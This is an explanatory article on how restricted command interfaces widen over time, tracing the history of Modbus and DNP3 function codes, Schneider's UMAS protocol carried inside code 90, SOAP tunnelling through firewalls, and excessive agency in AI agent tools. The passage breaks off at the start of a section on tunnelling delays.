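# Commercial pressure to widen restricted action interfaces: industrial protocols, restricted APIs and AI agents

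## Restricted action interfaces and how they widen

An action interface is the set of commands, or single operations, through which a user, a program or an AI agent can act on a system. A cash machine, for example, lets customers check a balance, withdraw money or change a PIN. Its interface is restricted because customers can act on the bank's computers only through those commands, so they cannot edit the ledger. Restricted interfaces are common in banking, industrial control and commercial software, and developers now build them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. Many of these interfaces now permit much more than they did at first, and commercial pressure is one possible reason.

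*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the classic case for a short command list. It sets out eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design small. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that ordinary use hardly ever exercises an improper path into a system, so finding a mistake that opens one takes line-by-line inspection, which is practical only for a small design. Another principle, "least privilege", is that each program and user should hold only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and reduces the number of programs an auditor must examine when someone misuses a privilege. They also recommended listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, because an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate and soon draws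 a complaint, while an error in a list of prohibitions allows something improper that may go unnoticed for years.

Restriction can also ensure that the right person makes a decision. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for it has to go to a manager.

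### Controllers, APIs and agent tools

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. Its owner can change what it does because its memory is user-programmable (*programmable logic controller*, glossary of the US standards institute NIST). Other devices exchange messages with it in an agreed format, called a protocol, in which a number called the function code specifies the operation to perform. Modbus, the first real case below, is a protocol that Modicon, the original PLC manufacturer, developed in 1979.

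An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that one program offers to others. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying arrangement as a "protected subsystem". Outside programs cannot access its data directly and can call its procedures only at designated entry points. Banks keep cryptographic keys in security modules built this way, which are sealed devices that answer a fixed set of calls.

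An AI agent's commands are its tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so a developer gives it a list of named functions, each with a description and a specification of its arguments. To act, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as an open standard with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), standardizes these exchanges. A program called a server offers tools, and any compatible application can fetch the list and call them. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

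The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) includes an example tool, `get_weather`, that takes a city name or postcode and only looks up the current weather there. Another example, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a free-text query in the database language SQL. Each is one entry in a tool list, but the SQL tool can do anything its database account is permitted to do.

Here, an action grammar is the set of formal rules for which commands an agent may issue, with which arguments and in which order. A grammar can be strict about form and still restrict very little. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) gives a complete grammar for tool calls, in which each call has an opening marker, a name, a set of arguments and a closing marker. The name may be any quoted string, and an argument may be any string, number, list or nested object. Enforcing this grammar ensures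 that calls are well formed, but limits on what they do have to come from further rules, which in that paper concern order in time.

### The command list and the reach

The reach of an interface is everything someone can bring about through it, including by combining its commands. The idea goes back to Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority in *Paradigm Regained*. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, while authority also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may send Bob messages. If she sends him copies of the text, which the rules allow, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never had permission.

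Two Unix commands can both copy one file into another yet require very different amounts of authority. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names. To open whatever files those names might designate, the program must be able to read and write every file its user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens the two files itself and passes them to the program already open, so the program needs access to nothing else and could do its work with a tiny fraction of the authority.

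An auditor also cannot tell how far a user's access could extend just by reading the list of what is permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way that a user, O'Hara, could access file X. Checking his current access is not enough, because he may be able to change the file's access settings, or change who may change them, and so on up. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, later proposed formal definitions that distinguish current bounds on authority from eventual ones.

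Suppose two interfaces connect to the same PLC. Interface A has forty commands, all read-only, and interface B has one command, "write any value to any address". Interface A is narrower in the sense that it can't change any values on the PLC, even though it has more commands.

A is more restricted in what a user could do to the plant, even though it has forty commands and B has one. Someone using A can read forty things but change none of them. Someone using B can set every output, and so start every motor, and can overwrite every stored setting. If the addresses include the memory that holds the control program, the user can also replace that program with one that supplies whatever commands B lacked. B allows all this because its command accepts any value and any address. Limited to one address and to values between 0 and 10, the same single command would make B a very narrow interface.

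A can still cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. A's forty commands rule out direct modification, provided that they only read. They don't prevent release, and a flood of read requests might keep a slow device too busy for its proper work. If one of the forty values is a maintenance password, A's user can use it to make modifications through another interface. An owner who mainly fears disclosure, such as a clinic with patient records, might reasonably prefer B if B returned nothing. How narrow an interface is therefore depends on which harm is being considered, and the number of commands is a poor guide to any of these harms.

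The same mismatch occurs with AI agents. An agent whose only tool is a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, can do nearly anything that its account on the machine allows. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that current agent frameworks act mostly through a few general-purpose tools such as a browser, a shell or a Python interpreter. Its experiments replaced these with more than 18,000 task-specific tools. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, gives the example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* of an application that needs to write its output to a file. A developer who provides a shell for this also makes every other shell command available. OWASP recommends a tool that can only write files.

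### Four ways of widening

An escape hatch is a command or field whose contents the interface does not restrict, so other operations can pass through it. The query field of `execute_sql` is an example. A gate is a check that someone or something must pass before a command takes effect, such as a key switch, a password or an approval prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder had a near equivalent, the "prescript", a rule to follow before access that creates an opportunity for human judgment. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends a gate in which a person can deny tool calls. According to the protocol's overview, MCP itself cannot enforce its consent principles, so whether the gate exists depends on whoever builds the application.

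The reach of an interface can grow because:

- someone adds new commands;
- someone uses an escape hatch to pass through operations that the list does not name;
- old commands gain effects, either through the data they carry or in combination with one another;
- someone relaxes a gate.

An invented pumping station illustrates all four. A PLC runs two pumps that fill a town's water tank. The water company hires a contractor to monitor the station remotely and gives him four commands. He can read the tank level, read whether each pump is running, set a target level between 2 and 4 metres, and forward a diagnostic message to the pumps' motor drives. The manufacturer included the forwarding command for its own service staff, and the PLC does not check what the message contains. The PLC ignores everything except the read commands unless a technician has turned a key switch on the station wall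 to "remote".

After a winter of night call-outs, the contractor asks for two new commands, "start pump" and "stop pump". The manufacturer adds them, and they appear in the next edition of the manual.

The water company then wants to save electricity by running the pumps more slowly. The interface has no command for setting the speed, but from the first day the drives have accepted a speed setting inside a diagnostic message. The contractor's programmers start using that message to get around the restriction.

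Next the company lays a pipe to a neighbouring village. Its engineers program the PLC to open the valve on that pipe whenever the target level is above 3.5 metres. "Set target level" has the same name and permitted range as before, but it now also turns the village's water on and off. Real equipment works in much the same way. In the motor-drive example in the Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus*, writing one bit makes the motor run in reverse only because of what the drive stores at that address. Combining commands at the station has a similar effect. The manufacturer tested "stop pump" for servicing one pump while the other ran. Sending it to both pumps leaves the town with only the water in the tank.

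The last restriction is the key switch. The technician lives forty minutes away and has to drive out for every adjustment, until one day he leaves the switch at "remote" and nobody asks him to turn it back.

An auditor who compared the command list from the contractor's first day with the current one would find two new entries, "start pump" and "stop pump", but not the speed control, the village valve or the idle key switch. A history based only on an interface's published command lists will therefore understate how far the interface has widened, and will make new commands look like the main cause even if they weren't.

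OWASP's guidance instead traces excessive agency in AI applications to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Excessive functionality includes open-ended commands and unneeded ones, such as a tool that developers tried, replaced with a better one and never disconnected. Excessive permissions let a tool do more in downstream systems than it needs to, as when a tool meant only to read data logs in to the database with an account that can also delete. Excessive autonomy mostly means missing gates. This scheme suits an inspection of one application at one point in time. To explain growth over time, it helps to distinguish new commands from escape hatches, because someone has to decide to add a command, while an escape hatch may have been there unused for years.

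### Scope creep and its neighbours

Scope creep is the gradual growth of an interface's reach beyond its original purpose. Most product growth does not count as scope creep. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), Koops examined the equivalent term for data-processing systems, including why authors use it rather than "innovation". He defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in a system's proper activity. Each step looks like more of the same, but eventually the system does something different in kind, without the debate that such a change called for.

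At the pumping station, a third pump with its own status reading would therefore be ordinary growth. The "start pump" command is harder to classify. If the water company had openly decided that the contractor should operate the station, repeated its safety assessment and rewritten the contract, the command would be part of a new product with a new purpose. But it was added as a convenience for a contractor hired to monitor the station, which makes it creep. The classification depends on what the owner decided and whether anyone repeated the checks that justified the original list. Records of such decisions are often sparse for older systems, so classifying their commands is partly a matter of judgment.

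Scope creep differs from a software bug in that it usually involves no departure from the specification. Miller and Shapiro gave the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs little more than a window to draw in and perhaps one file for saved games. On ordinary operating systems of the time, it ran with all of its user's authority, so it could have searched the user's email and sold what it found. They called such flaws "not bugs in the usual sense", since each operating system was functioning as specified. Some cases are borderline. OWASP describes a tool that should run one particular shell command but fails to block others, which is a bug that creates an escape hatch. Few people object when a manufacturer fixes a bug, but closing the diagnostic channel at the pumping station would take away the speed control that the water company now relies on.

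Widening can also be confused with a more capable user behind an unchanged interface. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, separates three properties of an agent. Its action space, the set of actions it can take, depends on its tools. Its autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, and its capacity for complex goals depends on the underlying model and its memory. Replacing the model with a stronger one while keeping the same tools therefore leaves the action space unchanged. The stronger agent may still find combinations of commands that its predecessor missed, and the danger may well rise as a result, but the interface has not widened because it always allowed those combinations. An owner who judged the interface safe because earlier users were clumsy loses that protection even though nobody has changed the command list.

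Stein's division differs from the one used here on one point, a setting that lets a coding agent skip its permission prompts. He counts it as autonomy, outside the action space. Here it counts as widening, because commands that used to wait for a person's approval now take effect without it. To tell a widened interface from a stronger user after an incident, an investigator would need to know the commands, the contents of any open fields, the equipment behind them and the state of the gates, before and after. If all of these match, the change is in the user.

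## New commands: how the Modbus function codes accumulated

New commands should be the easiest kind of widening to trace, because manufacturers normally document them. Modbus is a convenient test because dated lists of its function codes run from 1996 to 2012. The totals do not rise steadily. The manufacturer's 1996 list had 24 codes, while the lists for general use had 13 in 2002 and have had 19 since 2004.

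### A request and its reply

Modicon (1996) set out the message format in its *Modbus Protocol Reference Guide*. A request consists of a device address, a function code, whatever data the function needs, and an error check. In the guide's worked example, a computer asks device 6 for the contents of three holding registers, which are 16-bit memory words that other devices can both read and write. Their numbers are 40108 to 40110. In the protocol's binary format the request takes eight bytes, shown here in hexadecimal:

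| Bytes | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 06 | Address | Device 6 |
| 03 | Function code | Read holding registers |
| 00 6B | Data | Start at register 107 |
| 00 03 | Data | Read three registers |
| two bytes | Error check | Checksum of the bytes above |

The leading 4 in "40108" marks a holding register, which function code 03 already implies, so the request omits it. The protocol also counts registers from zero, so 40108 becomes 107. The reply repeats the controller's address and the function code, then gives the number of data bytes (six) and the three values (555, 0 and 99). A controller that cannot carry out a request returns the function code with its highest bit set (83 instead of 03), followed by a number that identifies the reason. This leaves only codes 1 to 127 for commands.

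None of these fields identifies the sender. The error check detects corruption on the line, but any device can calculate it, so it does not block unauthorized senders.

### The table of 1996

The guide contains a table of 24 function codes and the six families of Modicon controllers that might support them. Grouped by which controllers support them, the codes are as follows:

| Codes | Operation | Controllers |
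|---|---|---|
| 01–07, 15–17 | Read and write data, read status and identity | All six families |
| 08 | Diagnostics | Separate table |
| 09, 10 | Program and poll | 484 |
| 11, 12 | Read the communications counter and log | 384, 584, 984 |
| 13, 14 | Program and poll | 384, 584, 984 |
| 18, 19 | Program, reset the communications link | 884, M84 |
| 20, 21 | Read and write extended register files | 584, 984 |
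| 22–24 | Change selected bits of a register, write and read registers in one exchange, read a queue | 984-785 only |

"Program" here means loading or changing the control program. This can take a controller some time, so the computer polls it to check whether it has finished.

Ten codes work on all six controller families. They can read every type of data and write outputs and registers, singly or in blocks, and some of the write commands override the controller's memory protection. No controller supports all 24 codes. Leaving diagnostics aside, the 484, 884 and M84 each support 12, the 384 supports 14, and the 584 and 984 each support 16. One model, the 984-785, supports 19. Because the list covers the whole product range, it can grow whenever the manufacturer introduces a new family, even if controllers already in factories gain no commands.

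The code numbers may not show the order in which Modicon added the codes. If they did, the 484's programming codes would have come first and the 984-785's three extra codes last. Some sales dates fit that order. According to MRO Electric's *Timeline, CPUs and Programming of the Modicon PLC Series*, a parts dealer's blog post, the 484 was on sale from 1977 and the 984 from 1985. But Schneider Electric, which later owned Modicon, dates the 384 to 1975 in its company history, and the 384 uses the higher-numbered pair of programming codes, 13 and 14. The 384 and 484 are both older than Modbus, which dates from 1979, so Modicon presumably added Modbus to them afterwards. The 484 also supports codes 15 to 17 but none of codes 11 to 14, so either Modicon updated it later or the numbers do not follow the order of invention. Codes 22 to 24 were probably late additions, because they have the highest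 numbers and only one model of the newest family supports them. The guide is revision J, and earlier revisions might give firmer dates.

The table lists three separate programming commands for different groups of controllers, which suggests that the groups loaded their programs in incompatible ways and that Modicon gave each its own code. That is commercial pressure in a weak sense, because a company can hardly sell a controller that nobody can program. The table doesn't record why the codes were added, so it is not evidence that customers asked for them or that anyone at Modicon argued against them.

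In *Open MODBUS/TCP Specification*, written for Schneider about the version of Modbus that runs over internet protocols, Swales (1999) gave reasons for a few of the other codes. He wrote that code 07 was meant to keep early networks responsive on slow lines by fetching eight status bits in one short message. He described code 23, which writes one range of registers and reads another in a single exchange, as the most efficient way to keep a controller and an input/output module up to date with each other, and code 24 as useful for logging events. These codes save time but let a computer do little that it couldn't already do. It could already read and write registers with codes 03 and 16. It could also change one bit of a register without code 22, by reading the register and writing back the changed value, though this might overwrite a change made by something else in between.

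The programming codes extend the protocol's reach much further, since they can replace the control program. They do not clearly count as scope creep, because the protocol's maker apparently acknowledged programming as a purpose of Modbus. The 1996 guide lists programming panels among the typical devices that send requests, and describes loading a program as an ordinary use of a function code. In 1999, however, Swales called programming an "alternate use" of the protocol. Schneider's history describes the Modbus of 1979 as a way to connect computers to controllers, which fits both views.

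The table was also probably incomplete. Swales lists four codes that it lacks, taken from "the MODBUS protocol manuals". Code 40 programs controllers through Concept, a later Modicon software package, code 125 replaces a device's firmware, code 126 is another programming command for the 584 and 984, and code 127 reports a local address. According to MRO Electric, the 584 went off sale in 1984, so code 126 is unlikely to have been new in the late 1990s, although Modicon may have created it for the 984, which was still on sale. If code 126 did exist by 1996, the manufacturer's own reference table omitted at least one command that could program a controller.

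### From 24 codes to 19

Swales wanted equipment from different makers to work together, and he found fourteen of the existing codes suitable for this. He graded them by how widely and consistently manufacturers had implemented them. The lowest grade, the "minimum useful set", has only two codes, 03 for reading registers and 16 for writing them. He judged the other fourteen "too machine-dependent". They include every programming command, and he called this side of the protocol "baggage". Schneider presumably stood to gain from a protocol that other makers could adopt easily, so here a commercial interest favoured a shorter list.

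He left the accumulated function codes in place because many products already used Modbus, and he wrote that "disruption to existing implementations must be avoided". A computer could find out whether a device supported a code by sending the code and checking the reply.

*MODBUS Application Protocol* (Dube and Camerini, 2002), a draft by two Schneider employees for the internet's main standards body, reduced the list to 13 codes. It left out codes 07 and 24 and added code 43, which reads a device's maker, model and version. The draft covers only Modbus over internet protocols. The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* of the same month also covers serial lines and has the same 13 codes, so the draft's narrower scope doesn't seem to explain the low number.

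According to Elipse Software's *The Modbus Protocol*, Schneider transferred the rights in the protocol to the Modbus Organization in April 2004. That June the organization, then called Modbus-IDA, published the *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2004), which has 19 public codes. The six additions since 2002 are 07, 08, 11, 12, 17 and 24. All six were in the 1996 table, so comparing only the 2002 and 2004 lists would make restored commands look like new ones. Five of the six only read information, but code 08, diagnostics, also has an option that makes a device listen to the network without answering.

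The 2004 edition divides the codes into three categories, and Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2006) has the same division with the same totals:

- **Public codes.** The organization documents and validates these, and guarantees that each number has one meaning. There are 19.
- **User-defined codes.** Companies can give these numbers whatever meaning they like, and two companies may choose the same one. The ranges 65–72 and 100–110 contain 19 numbers.
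- **Reserved codes.** Some companies use these in legacy products, and they are not available for public use. There are 11 whole codes: 9, 10, 13, 14, 41, 42, 90, 91, 125, 126 and 127.

Together these take up 49 of the 127 possible numbers. A shortage of numbers therefore cannot explain why the public list stopped growing.

The public list of 2006 includes 18 of the 24 codes in the 1996 table. It omits the five codes that program or poll particular controllers and the command that resets the link of the 884 and M84. Four of these six, codes 9, 10, 13 and 14, moved to the reserved annex. Codes 18 and 19 are in neither the public list nor the annex, and neither is Swales's code 40. The 2006 list adds only code 43, so the published total fell from 24 to 19 in ten years.

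Changing the list of codes in the specification did not alter equipment already installed in factories, so a 984 controller that accepted programming commands in 1995 would still accept them in 2007. Modbus-IDA acknowledged in its definition of the reserved codes that companies were still using them, and Schneider has used one of them, code 90, in much newer controllers. The public specification still defines two error replies, "acknowledge" and "device busy", for use with programming commands that it no longer describes.

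Newer products may also have short lists of function codes. Schneider Electric's *What are the Modbus Function Codes supported by the new UNITY Momentum* lists 14 of the 19 public codes for one recent range of controllers and no programming codes. Engineers still have to load programs into these controllers, so they must use a route that the list leaves out.

Counting whole codes also misses changes inside a code. In 2002 code 43 had one published subtype, for identifying devices. By 2004 it had a second, which carries commands from CANopen, another industrial protocol. Swales had similarly suggested extending existing codes if controllers came to need much larger memory spaces, and thought codes 20 and 21 the most appropriate. Code 08, for diagnostics, shrank from 17 subfunctions in the 1996 guide to 15 in the 2006 specification, which reserves the other two.

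The Modbus Organization's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2012) kept the same 19 public codes, user ranges and 11 reserved codes. Most of the changes are to wording, such as "Report Server ID" for "Report Slave ID". This version is still the one on the organization's website, where *Specifications and Implementation Guides* marks the 1996 guide as obsolete and suitable only for work with legacy equipment.

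| Date | Source | Codes for general use | Codes set apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Modicon | 24, not all on every controller | None |
| March 1999 | Swales | 14 | 14 |
| May 2002 | Dube and Camerini | 13 | A category without a list |
| June 2004 | Modbus-IDA | 19 | 11 |
| December 2006 | Modbus-IDA | 19 | 11 |
| April 2012 | Modbus Organization | 19 | 11 |

Any growth in the Modbus command list had mostly happened by 1996, over two decades of controllers. The surviving table does not establish when codes were added during that period. After that, the organization published one new code.

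### DNP3

Modbus might be unusual because it is old and very simple. DNP3 is a richer protocol that electric utilities use to monitor and operate equipment such as substations. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, describes it as the most widely used utility protocol in North America.

DNP3's list of request codes did grow, but slowly. The *DNP3 Quick Reference*, a draft summary dated November 2002, has 31 request codes, numbered 0 to 30. A later list in the documentation of Zeek, a program that monitors network traffic, has 34. It adds code 31, which activates a configuration, and codes 32 and 33, which are for authentication.

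Code 31 clearly extends what a computer can make a device do. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* defines it as an instruction to use the configuration that the request specifies. In Eaton's *EDR 5000 DNP3 field device profile*, a computer first uses older file commands to transfer a configuration file to the device, which adopts the new settings when it receives code 31. Those file commands already existed in 2002, so adding code 31 gave several old commands a new effect.

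The authentication codes have the opposite purpose. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) explains that its authentication messages take the form of additional function codes. Two of the three additions therefore let a device check who sent a request before acting on it. The Modbus Organization added authentication without new function codes. Its security protocol wraps ordinary Modbus messages in TLS, the encryption that also protects web traffic, and checks the identity of both sides with digital certificates.

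Three additions are weak evidence of a trend, and the two DNP3 lists come from a draft summary and a monitoring tool, not from successive editions of the standard. The count also starts in 2002, so it misses the protocol's first decade. DNP3's larger total does not make it wider than Modbus. Six of its codes are variants of one operation, freezing a counter's value, which another designer might have covered with one code and options. As with Modbus, few devices need every code. IEEE (2012), the current edition of the standard, defines several levels of the protocol, from a simple one for low-cost equipment on distribution lines to a complex one for full-featured systems.

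## Escape hatches: reserved codes, vendor extensions and tunnels

The public Modbus list has no command for loading a control program, so Schneider Electric loads programs on several of its controllers through function code 90, which carries a second set of commands. Function code 90 is an escape hatch because the Modbus specification does not restrict what a message with that code contains. Such escape hatches fall into three kinds: private slots, encapsulation commands and tunnels.

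A private slot is a command number whose meaning a standard leaves to individual manufacturers. Designers provide them because they can't foresee every product. A maker of industrial ovens, for example, can use one to add a "start cleaning cycle" command without waiting for a committee, and the standard's editors know not to give that number another meaning later. In Modbus, the private slots are the user-defined codes, and Dube and Camerini stated that a company needs no approval to use one.

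An encapsulation command is a published command whose data field carries another protocol's messages. Designers provide it so that people can reuse an existing network. For example, a factory wired for Modbus can operate equipment built for a different system over the same cables.

A tunnel is traffic sent in the form of an allowed service so that it passes a filter. It can work even if the service's designers did not plan for it, as long as the service has a field for arbitrary content and the filter does not examine that field. People build tunnels to cross a network boundary without asking its administrator to open another route.

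These definitions can overlap, since a manufacturer can put an entire protocol in a private slot. An escape hatch is also not necessarily dangerous. If the oven maker used its private slot only to report a temperature, the oven would gain one harmless command, though an auditor could not tell this from the standard alone.

### UMAS inside Modbus code 90

Unified Messaging Application Services (UMAS) is Schneider's own protocol for configuring, monitoring and controlling its PLCs. In *The secrets of Schneider Electric's UMAS protocol*, Nesterov, Komarov and Muravitsky (2022) of the security company Kaspersky examined the traffic between Schneider's engineering software and one of its M340 controllers. Each UMAS message travels as an ordinary Modbus message with function code 90. The data field begins with a session key, which identifies the connection, and a second function code, which specifies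 the real operation.

The table compares two such messages. The first four fields are the standard header for Modbus over internet protocols, as Dube and Camerini described it.

| Field | Size | Status query | Start of a program transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | 2 bytes | Pairs request and reply | Pairs request and reply |
| Protocol | 2 bytes | 0 (Modbus) | 0 (Modbus) |
| Length | 2 bytes | Bytes still to come | Bytes still to come |
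| Unit | 1 byte | Device address | Device address |
| Modbus function code | 1 byte | 90 | 90 |
| Session key | 1 byte | Current session | Current session |
| UMAS function code | 1 byte | "Get controller status" | "Begin download" |
| Data | Varies | Details of the query | Details of the transfer |

Suppose a plant owner wants to let the maintenance office check whether a controller is running, but not change its program. Both requests use Modbus function code 90, so a filter that reads only that code must either allow both or block both. The byte that distinguishes them comes two places after the function code, in a part of the message that the Modbus specification does not define. To tell them apart, a filter would need to parse UMAS as well as Modbus.

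Nesterov and colleagues give an abbreviated list of 17 UMAS functions, nearly as many as there are public Modbus function codes. Some report on the controller or its memory card, while others read and write blocks of memory, transfer the control program in either direction, or start and stop the controller. All of them use Modbus function code 90, so someone counting function codes would record them as one command. The one-byte field for the UMAS function allows up to 256. Nesterov and colleagues do not date the functions, so their list is evidence of how much code 90 permits, but not of whether that range has grown.

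UMAS does normally require a client to reserve a controller before changing it. The reservation prevents two engineers from making changes at once and also serves as authentication. Nesterov and colleagues report that flaws in successive versions of this check could let an attacker on the network change a controller without authorization, and that Schneider has released fixes.

They also describe the reserved Modbus codes as values that developers can use "according to their needs". But under the Modbus-IDA specification, to which they refer readers, reserved codes are "not available for public use". Schneider presumably has a claim to code 90 through its legacy products, although in 2023 it was still issuing updates for a controller that uses the code. If another manufacturer gave code 90 its own meaning, Schneider's software and that manufacturer's devices could misinterpret each other's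 messages.

Code 90 is therefore a private slot in practice, though only for companies that already used it. Schneider uses it to carry UMAS, an encapsulated protocol with its own list of commands, so its engineers may not think of the code as an escape hatch. The field is unrestricted only from the standpoint of someone who relies on the Modbus list, such as a plant owner who has bought a Modbus filter.

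The reason Schneider built a separate protocol is less clear. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says in *UMAS and the cybersecurity of this communications* (2024) that manufacturers created such protocols to distinguish themselves from competitors and make sure that buyers used only their products. It calls UMAS one of the best examples, but offers no evidence about Schneider's decision. There is also Swales's engineering reason for leaving programming codes out of a shared standard, which is that they depend too much on the particular controller. Both explanations could be true, since a private programming protocol also makes it harder for a customer to switch to another company's software.

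### An encapsulation command with a closed list

Modbus function code 43 is an official encapsulation command. The byte after the function code is a type number that identifies which interface the rest of the message belongs to. Of the 256 possible values, Modbus-IDA allows only 13 and 14 and reserves the rest. The Modbus Organization's 2012 edition still describes the same two types.

Type 14 identifies a device. Manufacturers can add up to 128 items of their own to the standard details, but a client can only read these items and cannot use them to change the device.

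Type 13 permits much more, because it carries CANopen commands that let a client read or write a device's stored entries and control the CANopen system. The Modbus specification leaves the details to a separate document from CAN in Automation, the organization responsible for CANopen. Modbus-IDA describes the transport as "interface agnostic", so CANopen has to supply any policy it needs.

Restricting the types therefore limits which protocols can pass through code 43 but does little to limit what those protocols can do. If a device supports both types, a rule that allows all of code 43 for an equipment inventory also allows CANopen writes. Unlike code 90, code 43 has public type numbers that are always in the same position. A plant owner can learn from the Modbus specification that type 14 only reads and that type 13 may do more than read, and can ask for a filter that separates them.

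Modbus-IDA also anticipated that a company could get around the closed list by creating its own encapsulation command in one of the user-defined slots and sending whatever it liked. The specification does not support a user-defined code with "the same or similar result" as code 43. A manufacturer can still create one, but a buyer who requires conformity with the specification has grounds to object. Code 90 already gives Schneider a similar facility under a reserved number.

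Of the two types, only type 13 fits the definition of an escape hatch, and only in relation to Modbus, because the CANopen commands still have their own specification.

### Web services through the firewall

A firewall filters traffic between a private network and the internet. Firewalls traditionally distinguish services by the port number that every connection carries. The web's protocol, HTTP, uses port 80, or port 443 when encrypted. By 2000 many firewalls allowed web traffic and blocked most other ports. This caused trouble for protocols that let a program on one computer call procedures on another. Microsoft's version, DCOM, assigned port numbers as needed, so an administrator could not open just one port for it.

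Microsoft promoted a different protocol, SOAP, which avoided the problem by using HTTP. The calling program writes its request in XML, a text format, in the body of an HTTP POST message, the kind that browsers use to submit forms. The firewall lets the message through as web traffic. The receiving server reads the XML, runs the procedure and puts the result in an ordinary HTTP response. David Chappell wrote on Microsoft's developer site that SOAP could work with any web server and that "firewalls are no longer a problem". *SOAP and "The trouble with firewalls"* (Rifkin, 2000) reproduces his text with disapproval.

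SOAP sent procedure calls over HTTP without adding any commands to it, using POST, which already carried forms and files. The server's owner still controlled which procedures callers could run. But firewall administrators could no longer allow web pages and block remote procedure calls by opening one port and closing another.

The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that administrators had good reasons to block such calls from untrusted sources. Leyden, in *Soap could slip up on security*, reported this criticism and a reply from Don Box, one of SOAP's designers, who pointed out that each SOAP call has an identifying HTTP header that a firewall could use to admit or reject it. Richard Stagg, a security architect, answered that blocking selected SOAP calls still gave an administrator much less control than filtering separate protocols. McDonald, in *I-D Publication Request*, a 2005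 mailing-list message, noted that firewalls and routers could easily filter by port, whereas inspecting SOAP messages required a fairly expensive gateway.

Even without SOAP, the name of an HTTP command did not reliably indicate its effects. GET is supposed to retrieve information without changing anything, and one article had treated this as an assurance for security staff. Lockhart criticized that article in *Article About SOAP Security*, a 2002 message to a group working on security standards. He wrote that anyone who thought GET could not write data did not know real web servers.

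#### The case for tunnelling

In August 2001, people working on SOAP at the World Wide Web Consortium argued about whether it needed to use port 80. Masinter (2001) pointed out that an administrator could open a new port on almost any firewall by changing one parameter. If that was easy, he argued, getting through firewalls was no reason to use HTTP. Bone (2001) agreed that different protocols should ideally have different ports, but asked whether Masinter had recently tried to sell software that required customers to reconfigure their firewalls. He wrote that there were "huge economic incentives" to use port 80, properly or not.

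In Lockhart's experience, a junior administrator or a consultant decided which ports to open, believed that fewer open ports were better, and might refuse to open one even if the chief executive asked. Developers therefore used port 80 or 443 and, in his words, "nobody complains". He thought almost everyone benefited, including firewall vendors, who could sell new products to inspect the traffic now arriving on port 80.

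These exchanges are good evidence that developers used tunnels to avoid asking permission and that commercial pressure was one reason. But Bone and Lockhart were describing their own experience, and neither measured how often administrators refused or how long approval took.

The argument also undermines itself if everyone follows it. Dan Weinreb, in a message that Nottingham (2001) replied to, observed that the same reasoning applied to nearly any new internet protocol. If every protocol moved to port 80, a rule allowing port 80 would allow all of them, and administrators would have to inspect the messages to allow some protocols and block others. Tunnelling saves each developer time but leaves most of the extra inspection to other people.

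#### The IETF's two answers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main technical standards, first gave general advice on this in 2002. In *On the use of HTTP as a Substrate*, Moore (2002) acknowledged that letting each new protocol through a firewall might require explicit permission, or even a software upgrade, which gave designers a strong incentive to reuse HTTP. But he presumed that a firewall that blocked unknown protocols did so as a deliberate policy. Whether or not the policy was good, he wrote, designers should not try to circumvent it, "particularly by masquerading as existing protocols".

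Moore recommended a separate port for any "substantially new service". A service counted as new if it was likely to use different data from the ordinary website on the same machine, if there was good reason to run it as separate software, or if administrators had good reason to distinguish its traffic. Under the last criterion, many remote procedure calls would need their own port even if they followed every rule of HTTP.

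Baker (2002) quoted an unofficial reply that he and two colleagues had written to this advice. They did not support using HTTP to evade firewall policies, but they thought the boundary between old and new services was unclear, because every web address could lead to a different service. They also thought separate ports would be expensive for companies to support, and that a protocol that used HTTP as documented should be free to use port 80. Moore accepted that each address might be a new application. But companies did restrict what their web servers could run, and he argued that putting several services on one port made it harder to apply a different policy to each.

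In 2022 the IETF replaced Moore's advice with Nottingham's *Building Protocols with HTTP*, which lists passing through firewalls among the reasons for using HTTP, along with familiarity and ease of use. Moore had valued separate ports because they let administrators identify traffic, but Nottingham treats this as a privacy concern and adds that some networks might block an unusual port.

Under the newer advice, an application that changes how HTTP works still must not use HTTP's ports, and one that does use them must keep to the registered commands, such as GET and POST, with their general meanings. Nottingham recommends that designers express what is specific to an application mainly in the message content and header fields, so that shared software can handle messages without understanding the application. This helps compatibility, but a filter that reads only the port and the HTTP command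 has very little information about what a message will do. Because the advice encourages new services to use genuine HTTP, the range of effects can grow while the command list stays fixed.

#### Did tunnelling avoid years of delay?

Defenders of tunnelling can argue that waiting for every firewall to admit every new protocol would have delayed useful services for years. This is plausible given what Moore himself wrote about permissions and upgrades, but the best-documented delay had a different cause.

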